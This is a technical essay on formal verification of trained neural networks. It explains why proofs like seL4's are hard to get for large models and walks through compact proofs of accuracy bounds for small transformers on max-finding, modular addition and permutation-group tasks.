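Trained networks are harder to correct than programs. The 151 small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. A model with that accuracy gets about 13,000 of the 17 million inputs wrong, so the theorem "it always picks the largest number" is false for that model. No line of code is responsible for a particular wrong answer. Further training might fix it, but might also break a right answer.

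A model with 13,000 errors can still satisfy a weaker specification, such as the accuracy specification with b = 0.95, so its errors don't rule out a proof of that specification. But a bound on average performance allows failure on any particular input, including one that an attacker is looking for. A kernel that handled 99.92% of requests correctly would not be secure, because an attacker could keep sending a request that it mishandles.

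An exact theorem can still be true over a limited range of inputs, as with the collision-avoidance networks. For a large model on all inputs, though, the exact theorem is usually false, so no amount of work could prove it.

### Size and retraining

According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too big for verification tools to be useful, and proofs that ignore rounding by treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. George and colleagues have now answered the objection about rounding by defining 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean bit by bit, but size is still a problem. Even the largest network in the verification competition was far smaller than a small language model, and the theorems about it covered only small changes to given images.

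Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of a system, and expects AI tools to change this. They have already done so for software, but they help much less with proofs about networks, where the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Retraining looks like a further problem because it can change every weight in a network. After a small local change to seL4, by contrast, most of the proof still applied. Gross and colleagues also warn that two models with similar training and performance may have learned quite different weights.

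However, they show how to write a proof that survives retraining. One part is a general argument, proved once, that a certain computation C never overstates the performance of any model M′ with the given architecture:

    for every M′,   C(M′)  ≤  average score of M′

The other part is a run of C on the model's current weights. When the weights change, only this run has to be repeated, and Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to all 151 models. If a new model works in an unexpected way, the argument stays valid but the bound may drop, possibly to zero. In this respect, a well-designed proof about a network is easier to maintain than seL4's. Retraining is a practical problem, and size is the harder part of this obstacle.

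### Demand and money

CompCert had users in aviation, where strong evidence helps with certification, and the military was interested in seL4. Ammann recalls that in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) uses a NASA example to show what people will pay when failure is very serious. NASA spent about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about 4 in total. At the average rate for professional code, the same program would have 6,000 to 20,000 bugs.

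Developers of language models mostly rely on tests, and research agendas reflect this. The summary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, mainly calls for better evaluations, safeguards, monitoring and preparation for failures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and its examples are access controls, isolation and limits on what data can leave a system. For AI agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that only run-time monitoring, which checks actions as they happen, has reached production use.

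Some money for proofs comes from a programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which the US National Science Foundation started with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Most of the programme's researchers come from control theory, formal methods and the study of computer-controlled physical systems, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

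ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt AI models for its programme, but moved the money to proof tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to pay for. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

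Engineers can write a specification for a firewall. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposed formal verification for AI-written code, for the software around a model and for containment measures. It also judged that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. Funders who believe in proofs have mostly spent their money on things other than the weights of large models. The shortage of money therefore seems to be more a result of the other obstacles than a reason no trained model has a proof like seL4's.

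| | seL4 and CompCert | A large trained model | Principle or practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | People wrote one for the whole system | People can write one for narrow properties but not for "does no harm" | Principle for broad properties, practice for narrow ones |
| Reasons | The designers could explain why the code worked | Training records none, though a later search may find some | Practice for controllers, unknown for language models |
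| Parts | CompCert's passes have separate theorems, while seL4's parts are entangled | Every layer reads and writes the same lists of numbers | Practice |
| Exactness | Programmers fixed the errors the proof exposed | Some errors remain after training | Principle for exact theorems, no obstacle to weaker bounds |
| Size and change | About 10,000 lines of C in seL4, with mostly local changes | Billions of weights, which can all change at once | Practice |
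| Demand | Aviation and defence | Developers mostly rely on tests | Practice |

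## How can an understood mechanism be turned into a proof?

The seL4 and CompCert proofs began with the designers' explanations of their own code. For a trained network, someone first has to find the explanation, which mechanistic interpretability tries to do by reverse-engineering the algorithm that the network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues turned such an explanation into compact proofs, which bound a given model's performance and take much less computation to check than running the model on every input would.

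Each theorem is a case of the accuracy specification described earlier, which requires an average score of at least b. An answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so the average score is the model's accuracy. Running the computation C on the model's weights produces b, and the general argument Q shows that C's output never exceeds the model's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations C performs. They leave Q out of this count because it is far shorter than even the list of weights. They also measure tightness, which is b divided by the model's true accuracy.

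Doing well on only one of these measures is easy. "Accuracy is at least 0%" needs no computation but is vacuous, and running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound but takes the most computation. Running the model on half of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves a bound of about 50% with half the computation. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross calls this the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the model. An explanation of the model should make it possible to beat that baseline.

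### Three paths through a small transformer

The model is the small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. It has one attention head and no MLP layer, and turns each number into a vector of length 32. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs.

Multiplying out the model's equations gives a sum over the four positions i, where tᵢ is the number at position i and "last" is the number at the final position:

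    attention aᵢ  is proportional to  exp( S(last, tᵢ) + s(last, i) )

    logits  =  sum over i of  aᵢ · ( W(tᵢ) + w(i) )  +  D(last)

The first line is the QK path, named after the query and key matrices. It determines how much attention each position gets. W and w make up the OV path, which determines how attending to a position changes the logits. D is the direct path, which skips the attention head. Capital S and W depend on the numbers in the sequence, while small s and w depend only on their positions. All five are tables we can compute from the weights.

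Gross and colleagues examined these tables in one model and then confirmed the patterns with summary statistics for all 151:

- S hardly depends on the last number, and rises by about 1.24 when tᵢ rises by 1. Since exp(1.24) is about 3.4, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.
- Each row W(t) is highest at the entry for t itself, by about 22 on average. The exceptions are numbers up to about 6, and only about 0.01% of sequences contain nothing larger.
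- The other three tables have little effect. Setting s to zero even raised the average accuracy slightly, from 99.92% to 99.93%.

So the model attends to the largest number and copies it. If the input is 12, 37, 40, 25, the 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 37, and the other two get practically none. The logits are then about 98% W(40), which is highest at 40.

This explains why the model usually works. It isn't a proof, because the small effects it ignores could add up on some inputs.

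### The cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs. Its argument Q takes one line, since the accuracy and the output of C are equal by definition. Any shorter proof has to handle inputs in groups.

Gross and colleagues need a lemma that accounts for how softmax distributes attention. If the proof used only the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst item, it would have to allow for the largest number getting no attention, and the proved accuracy would be 0%.

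Suppose the input is 38, 39, 40, 12, and consider the wrong answer 39. Each number in the sequence pushes the logit for 39 up or down relative to the logit for 40. In round figures close to the model's, the 40 pushes it down by 20, the 39 pushes it up by 20, and the 38 makes no difference. If the 40 has attention weight 1, then the 39 has 0.29, the 38 has 0.08 and the 12 has practically 0. Dividing the weighted sum of the pushes by the sum of the weights gives the total push, shown here between two similar inputs:

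    38, 38, 40, 12      −20              /  (1 + 0.08 + 0.08)   =  −17.2
    38, 39, 40, 12     (−20 + 5.8)       /  (1 + 0.08 + 0.29)   =  −10.4
    39, 39, 40, 12     (−20 + 5.8 + 5.8) /  (1 + 0.29 + 0.29)   =   −5.3

The top and bottom inputs are pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Whatever the weights are, the result for the mixed sequence lies between the results for these two. Its numerator (−14.2) is the average of their numerators, and its denominator (1.37) is the average of their denominators. A fraction formed this way from two fractions with positive denominators always lies between them.

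All three inputs end in 12, so the direct path adds the same amount to each. Therefore, if 40 beats 39 on both pure sequences, it also beats 39 on the mixed one. The same holds for every other wrong answer, so C only has to check pure sequences.

Positions complicate this a little, because s can give some of them more attention than others. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order puts all copies of the "other" number either where s attracts the most attention or where it attracts the least, so C checks both. For w, C adds the worst value over all positions. These simplifications would weaken the bound considerably in a model that depended more on order, but here they weaken it only a little.

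C goes through every combination of the largest number, the last number, the other number, and how many times the other number appears. That makes about 179,000 cases instead of 17 million inputs, and each case takes only a few steps once C has computed the five tables.

C must then turn these results into a count of sequences. For example, there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences that end in 12 and have one 40 and two smaller numbers in the first three positions, since the 40 can be in any of the three. If 38 of the 40 smaller numbers pass the test, C counts 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences as right. It counts the other 468 as wrong, although the model may get many of them right.

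The number of operations this proof needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, hence the name. On average it proves an accuracy of 95.3%. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force. With the same number of operations as this proof, brute force could check only about four of the 17 million inputs.

### Pessimal ablation

A proof that takes less computation than the cubic one can't include every combination of three numbers, so it has to leave out some of what the model computes and still be valid.

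Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the model that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, for example with zeros or averages. If the model still works, those parts were probably unimportant. But this doesn't prove anything about a particular input, where the real values may be worse than the replacements. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which replaces the ignored parts with the values that would make the model perform worst. If the model still gives the right answer, it will do so for any values those parts can take.

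They apply this to numbers well below the largest. In the model they studied most closely, attending to the largest number typically favours the right answer by at least 7. Attending to another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. The 43 matters less the further that number is below the largest, because it gets less attention:

| Distance below the largest number | Worst push towards a wrong answer |
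|---|---|
| 1 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 1.1 |
| 4 | about 0.3 |

At distance 1, the proof has to account for the specific number, because 13 is more than 7. From distance 3 on, the proof still succeeds in most cases if it uses the worst row of W.

The proof therefore includes a table that gives a gap g for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. C checks that the model is right whenever the smaller numbers are at least g below the largest. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of sequences. A naive search for the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and checking them counts towards the proof's length. Because C checks the gaps, nobody has to trust the search, as with CompCert's colouring heuristic.

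### Losing less to pessimism

Assuming the worst about several parts separately can be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose that the right answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and that C can afford to go through two variables at a time but not three:

    f(x, y):    20 or 22 when y = 1      10 or 12 when y = 2
    g(y, z):   −11 or −9 when y = 1      −1 or 1  when y = 2

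The smallest possible lead is 9, which is 20 − 11 at y = 1 and 10 − 1 at y = 2. Minimising f and g separately combines f at y = 2 with g at y = 1 and gives 10 − 11 = −1, which would not rule out a wrong answer.

The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of g for each y into the other term. These averages are −10 and 0, so the first term becomes f(x, y) plus the average, which is at least 10 for both values of y. The remainder of g is +1 or −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exact here. The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. In the trained models, several quantities depend only weakly on the last number, and Gross and colleagues average over it. The trick raises the accuracy established by the basic subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

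The finding that attention depends on the size of a number, and hardly at all on the last number, allows a further saving. If it were exactly true, the table S would have rank one, meaning that one could write it as

    S(last, t)  =  r(last) · z(t)

with two lists of 64 numbers instead of a table of 4,096. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits any table into a sum of such products, from the largest to the smallest. For S, the largest has a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13. In the largest, r is nearly constant and z rises steadily with t.

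C can use this product and assume the worst about the remainder. Softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row of S, so only differences within a row matter. The table S is itself a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out would use up much of the saving, so Gross and colleagues bound these differences without doing the full multiplication. A small case shows how:

    a  =  (2, −1)          B  has rows  (5, 4, 5)  and  (1, 0, 1)

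    a · B  =  (9, 8, 9)    largest difference: 1
    bound  =  2 × 1 + 1 × 1  =  3

The bound uses only the largest difference within each row of B, which is 1 for both rows. If a is replaced by a larger matrix, C can compute these differences once and reuse them for every row of that matrix. Here the bound is three times too high because it doesn't account for the two rows partly cancelling. These overestimates multiply over several matrices.

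### What the proofs achieved

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. These are the main ones, with the proved accuracy averaged over the models:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, with a low-rank approximation for attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
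| The same for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic for attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The "quadratic" proofs never multiply out the matrices for the parts in question, so the computation for those parts grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But on models this small, they need almost as much computation as the basic subcubic proof and prove less than half as much accuracy. They would have an advantage only on larger models, where C would still have to multiply out the matrices of the OV path.

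The cubic proof looks much better, particularly for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and reused the same strategies. With the original vocabulary of 64 numbers, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. For this task, then, the proof avoids checking a number of inputs that grows exponentially with their length.

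The results also provide more than an average. C bounds each group of inputs separately, so one can weight the groups by different probabilities to get a bound for another distribution. In the groups that pass, the model provably gets every input right. Gross told Filan that the same strategies could show that no input, or at most a certain number of inputs, leads to failure, though the bounds might be much worse.

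### Which finding supplied which lemma

| What is true of the model | What it contributes to the proof | What C saves |
|---|---|---|
| It has three paths | The lead of the right answer is a sum of parts that one can bound separately | C uses five tables instead of running the model |
| Attention is a softmax | Mixed sequences lie between pure ones | C checks only pure sequences |
| Order hardly matters | The proof can assume the worst positions | C tries two orders instead of all of them |
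| Attention grows about 3.4-fold per step | The gap table | C can ignore which small numbers appear |
| Attention hardly depends on the last number | Averaging and the rank-one approximation | C needs fewer combinations and smaller tables |
| The model copies the number it attends to | A check that each row of W favours the right answer | Nothing, as C still computes all of W |

The three paths and the softmax come from the architecture. The other four rows describe what the models learned. CompCert's proof has a similar list of design rules and lemmas, but the lemmas here hold for any weights, and the findings only show which lemmas will give a good bound.

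The last row is a gap in the explanation. The model has to pass information about 64 numbers through vectors of length 32, so W can't be a table with one value on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody has worked out how the weights still copy so well. Gross and colleagues think this gap is partly why they couldn't shorten that part of the proof.

### What has been checked

A complete proof would consist of Q and a record of every step in the run of C. Gross and colleagues give only Q. Q is an ordinary mathematical argument for human readers, and for the main subcubic theorem it is only a sketch. C is a program written with PyTorch. Gross, a developer of Rocq, told Filan that both parts could be done in a proof assistant, but the published proofs were not. For now, a reader has to trust the argument on paper, the program and PyTorch, which together form a much larger trusted base than a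 proof checker.

Rounding also leaves a gap. Q is about real numbers, but both C and the model run on 32-bit floating-point numbers. To connect them, one would have to prove two more bounds. One, ε, limits how much rounding can change the result of C. The other, ε′, limits how much it can change the model's accuracy. Then:

    accuracy of the model as it runs  ≥  b − ε − ε′

For accuracy, ε′ would have to account for inputs on which the top two logits are nearly equal, since rounding could change which is larger. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply both bounds, but left this for later work. For now, the theorem applies to an idealised model with exact arithmetic.

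### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations. In this approach, an explanation compresses what a model does. The proof's length measures how much the explanation compresses, and the tightness of the proof's bound measures how closely the explanation matches what the model computes (its faithfulness). The time spent finding the proof isn't counted.

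This could be useful if AI systems produce the explanations. OpenAI had one language model label the neurons of another, and Gross pointed out that it was hard to know how much to trust the labels. An AI system can give a neuron a plausible label that is wrong, but it can't get credit for a short, tight proof unless the proof is valid.

To test whether shorter proofs reflect more understanding, Gross and colleagues define a proof's unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about the model's structure were true. For brute force, it is 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰. For the cubic proof, it is the 12,800 entries in the five tables, or about 2¹⁴. For the subcubic proofs, it is between 2¹² and 2¹³.

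Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, but this is weak evidence. A computation that looks up fewer values usually takes fewer steps, and most of the trend comes from the large difference between brute force and everything else.

The evidence about faithfulness is more informative because it compares proofs of the same length. It shows that the same explanation gives better bounds for the models it fits better. To measure how well the rank-one description of attention fits a model, one can divide the size of the largest product in S by the size of the next. This ratio averages about 620. With one simple way of bounding the remainder, tightness rose by about 2 percentage points for every 100 added to the ratio, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. In the models with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for 22% to 42%.

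Across different kinds of proof, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding prove lower accuracies. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the combined data. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation but also ignore more of the model. Tightness is therefore a fair measure of an explanation only among proofs of similar length.

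Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability. They consider compact proofs promising because these proofs reflect many of the criteria, including simplicity, which other approaches often neglect. (Jaburi wrote the final text of the cubic proof's main theorem, and so is not a neutral judge.) But proof length measures only one kind of simplicity, how much work an explanation takes to check. An explanation can be short to state and still take a lot of work to check.

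A more serious doubt is how much the best proofs depend on the explanation. Gross and colleagues remark that their proofs hardly refer to what the model is doing until the rank-one step. Before that, the proofs rely mostly on which quantities vary a lot and which vary little. The cubic proof, which gives the best result apart from brute force, never uses the fact that attention grows with the size of the number. Only the shortest proofs require the full explanation, and they have the weakest bounds.

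People have so far learned only a little about models from these proofs. For example, replacing every row of the direct path with the average row barely changes the bound, which shows that this path hardly depends on the last number. Gross and colleagues say none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

People also had to do the hardest part, which was deciding how to divide the inputs. Gross told Filan that he first chose a budget, such as the square of the vocabulary size, and then looked for divisions that captured as much of the variation as the budget allowed. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems might now be able to do this work, but they would have to choose what to ignore as well as fill in the details, because a poor choice leads to a valid proof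 of a useless bound.

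## Does the method work on other learned algorithms?

Researchers have extended compact proofs to two other kinds of small network, one that adds numbers modulo 59 and one that combines rearrangements of five objects. Both contain ReLU neurons, unlike the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress, so these networks are a harder test even though they have fewer possible inputs.

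### Why ReLU layers resist compression

If a network did nothing but multiply by matrices, one could multiply the matrices together in advance, and a proof could use the resulting matrix for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that ReLUs between the matrices prevent this. The numbers that get through each ReLU depend on the input, so no single matrix works for every input. The MLP layer they study has 512 neurons, far too many for a proof that splits into cases.

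In earlier work on modular addition from 2023, groups led by Nanda and by Zhong worked out what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but neither explained how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong's group confirmed its description by running the layer on every input, which counts as brute force by the standards of compact proofs.

### Adding on a clock face

The model takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by 59. It is a one-layer transformer with its attention fixed, so that it always gives a and b a weight of one half each. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm that such models learn "pizza". It has four steps:

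1. Place each number on a circle, at angle ka for a and kb for b. Here k is a multiple of 2π/59.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points.
3. Double the midpoint's angle.
4. Score each possible answer c by how close the result is to the direction of kc.

An ordinary clock shows why this works. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 1, and doubling gives 2, which is 14 on a 12-hour clock. In symbols:

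    midpoint  =  cos(k(a−b)/2) · ( cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2) )

    score(c)  =  |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c))

The second factor of the score is largest when c is the right answer. The first factor causes trouble when a and b are nearly opposite each other. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction to double. The model avoids this problem by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has four circles, with k equal to 2π/59 times 12, 18, 21 and 22.

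The MLP layer carries out the third step, and this is the step that nobody had explained.

### How ReLUs double an angle

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond almost entirely to one circle. A neuron's input on that circle is proportional to cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ), where the angle φ, its input phase, varies from neuron to neuron. The neuron's effect on the score of answer c is proportional to cos(kc + ψ), where ψ is its output phase. In the trained weights, ψ is almost exactly 2φ.

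Write s for k(a+b)/2 and t for kc. Leaving out the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron on the circle, the neurons together add this to the score of c:

    sum over neurons i of   wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(t + 2φᵢ)

The phases φᵢ are spread around the whole circle. With more and more neurons, the sum would approach an area under a curve:

    ∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ        once around the circle

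This integral can be worked out by hand. Substitute u = s + φ, so that t + 2φ = 2u − (2s − t), and expand the second cosine:

    cos(2u − (2s − t))  =  cos 2u · cos(2s − t)  +  sin 2u · sin(2s − t)

ReLU(cos u) equals cos u for u between −π/2 and π/2, and 0 on the other half of the circle. On the half that remains, cos u · sin 2u has opposite values at u and −u, so the second term cancels. This leaves

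    cos(2s − t) · ∫ cos u · cos 2u du          from −π/2 to π/2

Since cos u · cos 2u = (cos u + cos 3u)/2, the integral is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The result is (2/3) · cos(2s − t), which is (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)), the score the algorithm needs. If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU passes the other half of the circle, but the integral is the same.

The layer doubles the angle because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. The real layer has a finite number of neurons, and each one acts as a rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The neuron's weights set the rectangle's width, and its phase sets the point on the curve that gives the height.

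### Bounding the error of the rectangles

The proof has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area. Suppose a rectangle runs from v to v′ and takes its height from the curve at φ. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance d from φ the curve is at most 2d away from the top of the rectangle. Adding this up across the rectangle gives

    error  ≤  (φ − v)² + (v′ − φ)²

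(If φ lies outside the rectangle, the bound is the difference of the two squares.) The proof sums these bounds over all the neurons, then adds the sum of wᵢ · |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| because the output phases are not exactly twice the input phases.

None of these terms depends on a, b or c, so one sum covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs and all 59 possible answers, with only a few operations per neuron. Brute force would have to run the whole layer on each pair. The calculation needs no case splits, although the layer has 512 ReLUs.

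Yip and colleagues actually apply the bound to only part of the layer. They write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, and because it is linear, a table can describe it. The |x|/2 part repeats every half circle, so they can lay one half over the other, which makes the rectangles narrower. These are the results for the main model, as a share of the average size of the integral:

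| Circle (k as a multiple of 2π/59) | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error, by brute force | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

A bound of 100% would be vacuous, since assuming that the neurons contribute nothing already gives it. The proved bounds are below 100%, but they are more than ten times the true error. To prove them, Yip and colleagues have to assume that the rectangles' errors all go in the same direction. In the model, a stretch with too much width often lies next to one with too little, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this without much more computation. The phases are also spaced irregularly. On the first circle, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about what random placement would give.

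The explanation holds for many, but not all, of the 151 trained models. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main circle for its input and output, except neurons whose largest component is a constant. Those 100 models have 358 circles in total. The true errors are small on 295 of these circles, where the median bound is 47% of the vacuous bound.

### What the addition proof leaves out

The bound covers one part of one layer, and Yip and colleagues don't turn it into a bound on accuracy. A complete proof would also have to bound the error in the x/2 part, the layer's biases, and the signals that bypass the layer. They expect it would be fairly straightforward to write a check of the whole model that runs in time proportional to its number of weights, but they have not written one.

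Some of what the bound ignores also affects how the model works. If the pizza formula were the whole story, the scores should shrink when a and b are nearly opposite. In fact the formula fits the model's scores less well (R² = 0.86) than the same formula without the shrinking factor (R² = 0.98). Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker signal in most neurons, on a circle with twice the main value of k. It adds a term proportional to

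    −cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer when the main term is weak. On the clock, doubling k moves both 1 and 7 to the position of 2, so their midpoint is also there, as far from the centre as possible.

### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two things into a third in which every step can be undone. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies a more complicated group, S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the rearrangement with the same effect as doing y and then x. Unlike in addition, the order matters. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

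Researchers had already published two explanations of such networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and uses its ReLUs to multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron instead responds to whether the result belongs to a certain set, called a coset, such as the rearrangements that send position 2 to position 4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this disagreement as their example of why interpretability needs agreed ways to judge explanations.

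Wu and colleagues looked at the weights again and found a structure that accounts for both. In its simplest form, each position p has a number a[p], and there is a neuron for each pair of positions (i, j):

    neuron(i, j)  =  ReLU( a[p] − a[q] )

    p = the position that x sends to i
    q = the position to which y sends j

When this neuron is on, it lowers the score of every answer that sends j to i, relative to the other answers.

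The right answer always gets the highest score if the five numbers in a are all different. If doing y and then x sends j to i, then p and q are the same position, so the neuron is off. Nothing is therefore subtracted from the right answer's score. For a wrong answer, the differences a[p] − a[q] over its five pairs (i, j) add up to 0, because each position appears once as p and once as q. Some of these differences are not zero because the five numbers are all different, so at least one must be positive. The ReLU passes that difference, which lowers the wrong answer's score.

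With three positions, the numbers 0, 1 and 2, an x that swaps the first two positions and a y that swaps the last two:

    right answer (1→2, 2→3, 3→1):      0 + 0 + 0  =  0

    wrong answer (nothing moves):      ReLU(1−0) + ReLU(0−2) + ReLU(2−1)  =  2

Geometrically, the positions are the corners of a regular shape, and the numbers are the corners' heights in some direction. For four objects the shape is a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues recovered one directly from the weights of a trained network. For five objects it is the tetrahedron's four-dimensional counterpart. The networks combine several circuits of this kind, some built on larger shapes.

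Both earlier explanations are partly right. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found are the ones that move the corners around. Since neuron (i, j) depends on x only through the position that x sends to i, it responds the same way to many rearrangements, as Stander and colleagues observed. Both groups described single neurons correctly, but not how the weights of different neurons fit together.

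The new explanation also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest shape for the first set has 5 corners and so needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the second has 10 corners and needs 100.

### From one run to 14,400 inputs

In an ideal version of this circuit, the score of an answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. The right answer's lead is therefore the same for every input, and running the ideal network once is enough to find it. The proof then has to show that the real network is close enough to the ideal one:

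1. A separate program labels each neuron with its shape, its pair of corners and its direction. The verifier checks that the labels describe a valid circuit and builds the ideal network from them.
2. It runs the ideal network on one input to find the lead, M.
3. For each input, it computes an upper bound L on how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. It counts the inputs for which M is greater than L. The real network must be right on all of these.

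Nobody has to trust the labelling program, and its running time doesn't count. The same is true of the search for the gap table in the proofs about the largest of four numbers.

The third step still visits every input, but it does less work on each. Brute force scores each of the 120 possible answers, while the verifier uses the overall size of the differences between the real and ideal weights to compute one bound that covers them all. The work therefore grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. For S₅, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20. The formulas suggest a much larger gap, but they ignore constant factors, which matter for a group this small.

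Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all essentially perfect. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average proven accuracy was only 50.4% because the results fell into two clusters, one near 100% and one at 0%.

### What the failed proofs showed

The networks with a bound of 0% still give the right answers, so the explanation was incomplete. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found two common ways they differed from the ideal circuit. In some networks, the direction that sets the heights varies from neuron to neuron. These networks also had larger weights and a worse training loss, which suggests that training had found a poor solution. In other networks, some pairs of corners have no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the addition networks approximate an integral.

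Together, these departures account for 45 of the 100 networks. For the other 55, the average proved accuracy was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds. All 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier explanations describe, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the gaps.

They also wrote a verifier based on the coset explanation alone, and it proved 0% for every network. That explanation specifies when a neuron is off, but not how strongly it responds otherwise, so the verifier has to use the worst-case response.

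Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation in the usual way, by changing parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets of the kind the explanation needs, so the explanation can't be true of those networks. The accuracies nevertheless changed in much the same way:

| Change to the network | Rearrangements of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
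|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of the weights for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs for one input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU(x) by \|x\| | 100% | 99.88% |

These tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it. A tight bound from a short proof is much stronger evidence, because the proof has to account for everything in the network that could change the answer.

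Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The coset explanation, for example, scored 0% but was still partly right. A failed proof is most useful when it leads someone to find a specific flaw, as with the two departures above.

### Later work

Neither study used a proof assistant, and Wu and colleagues also leave rounding errors aside.

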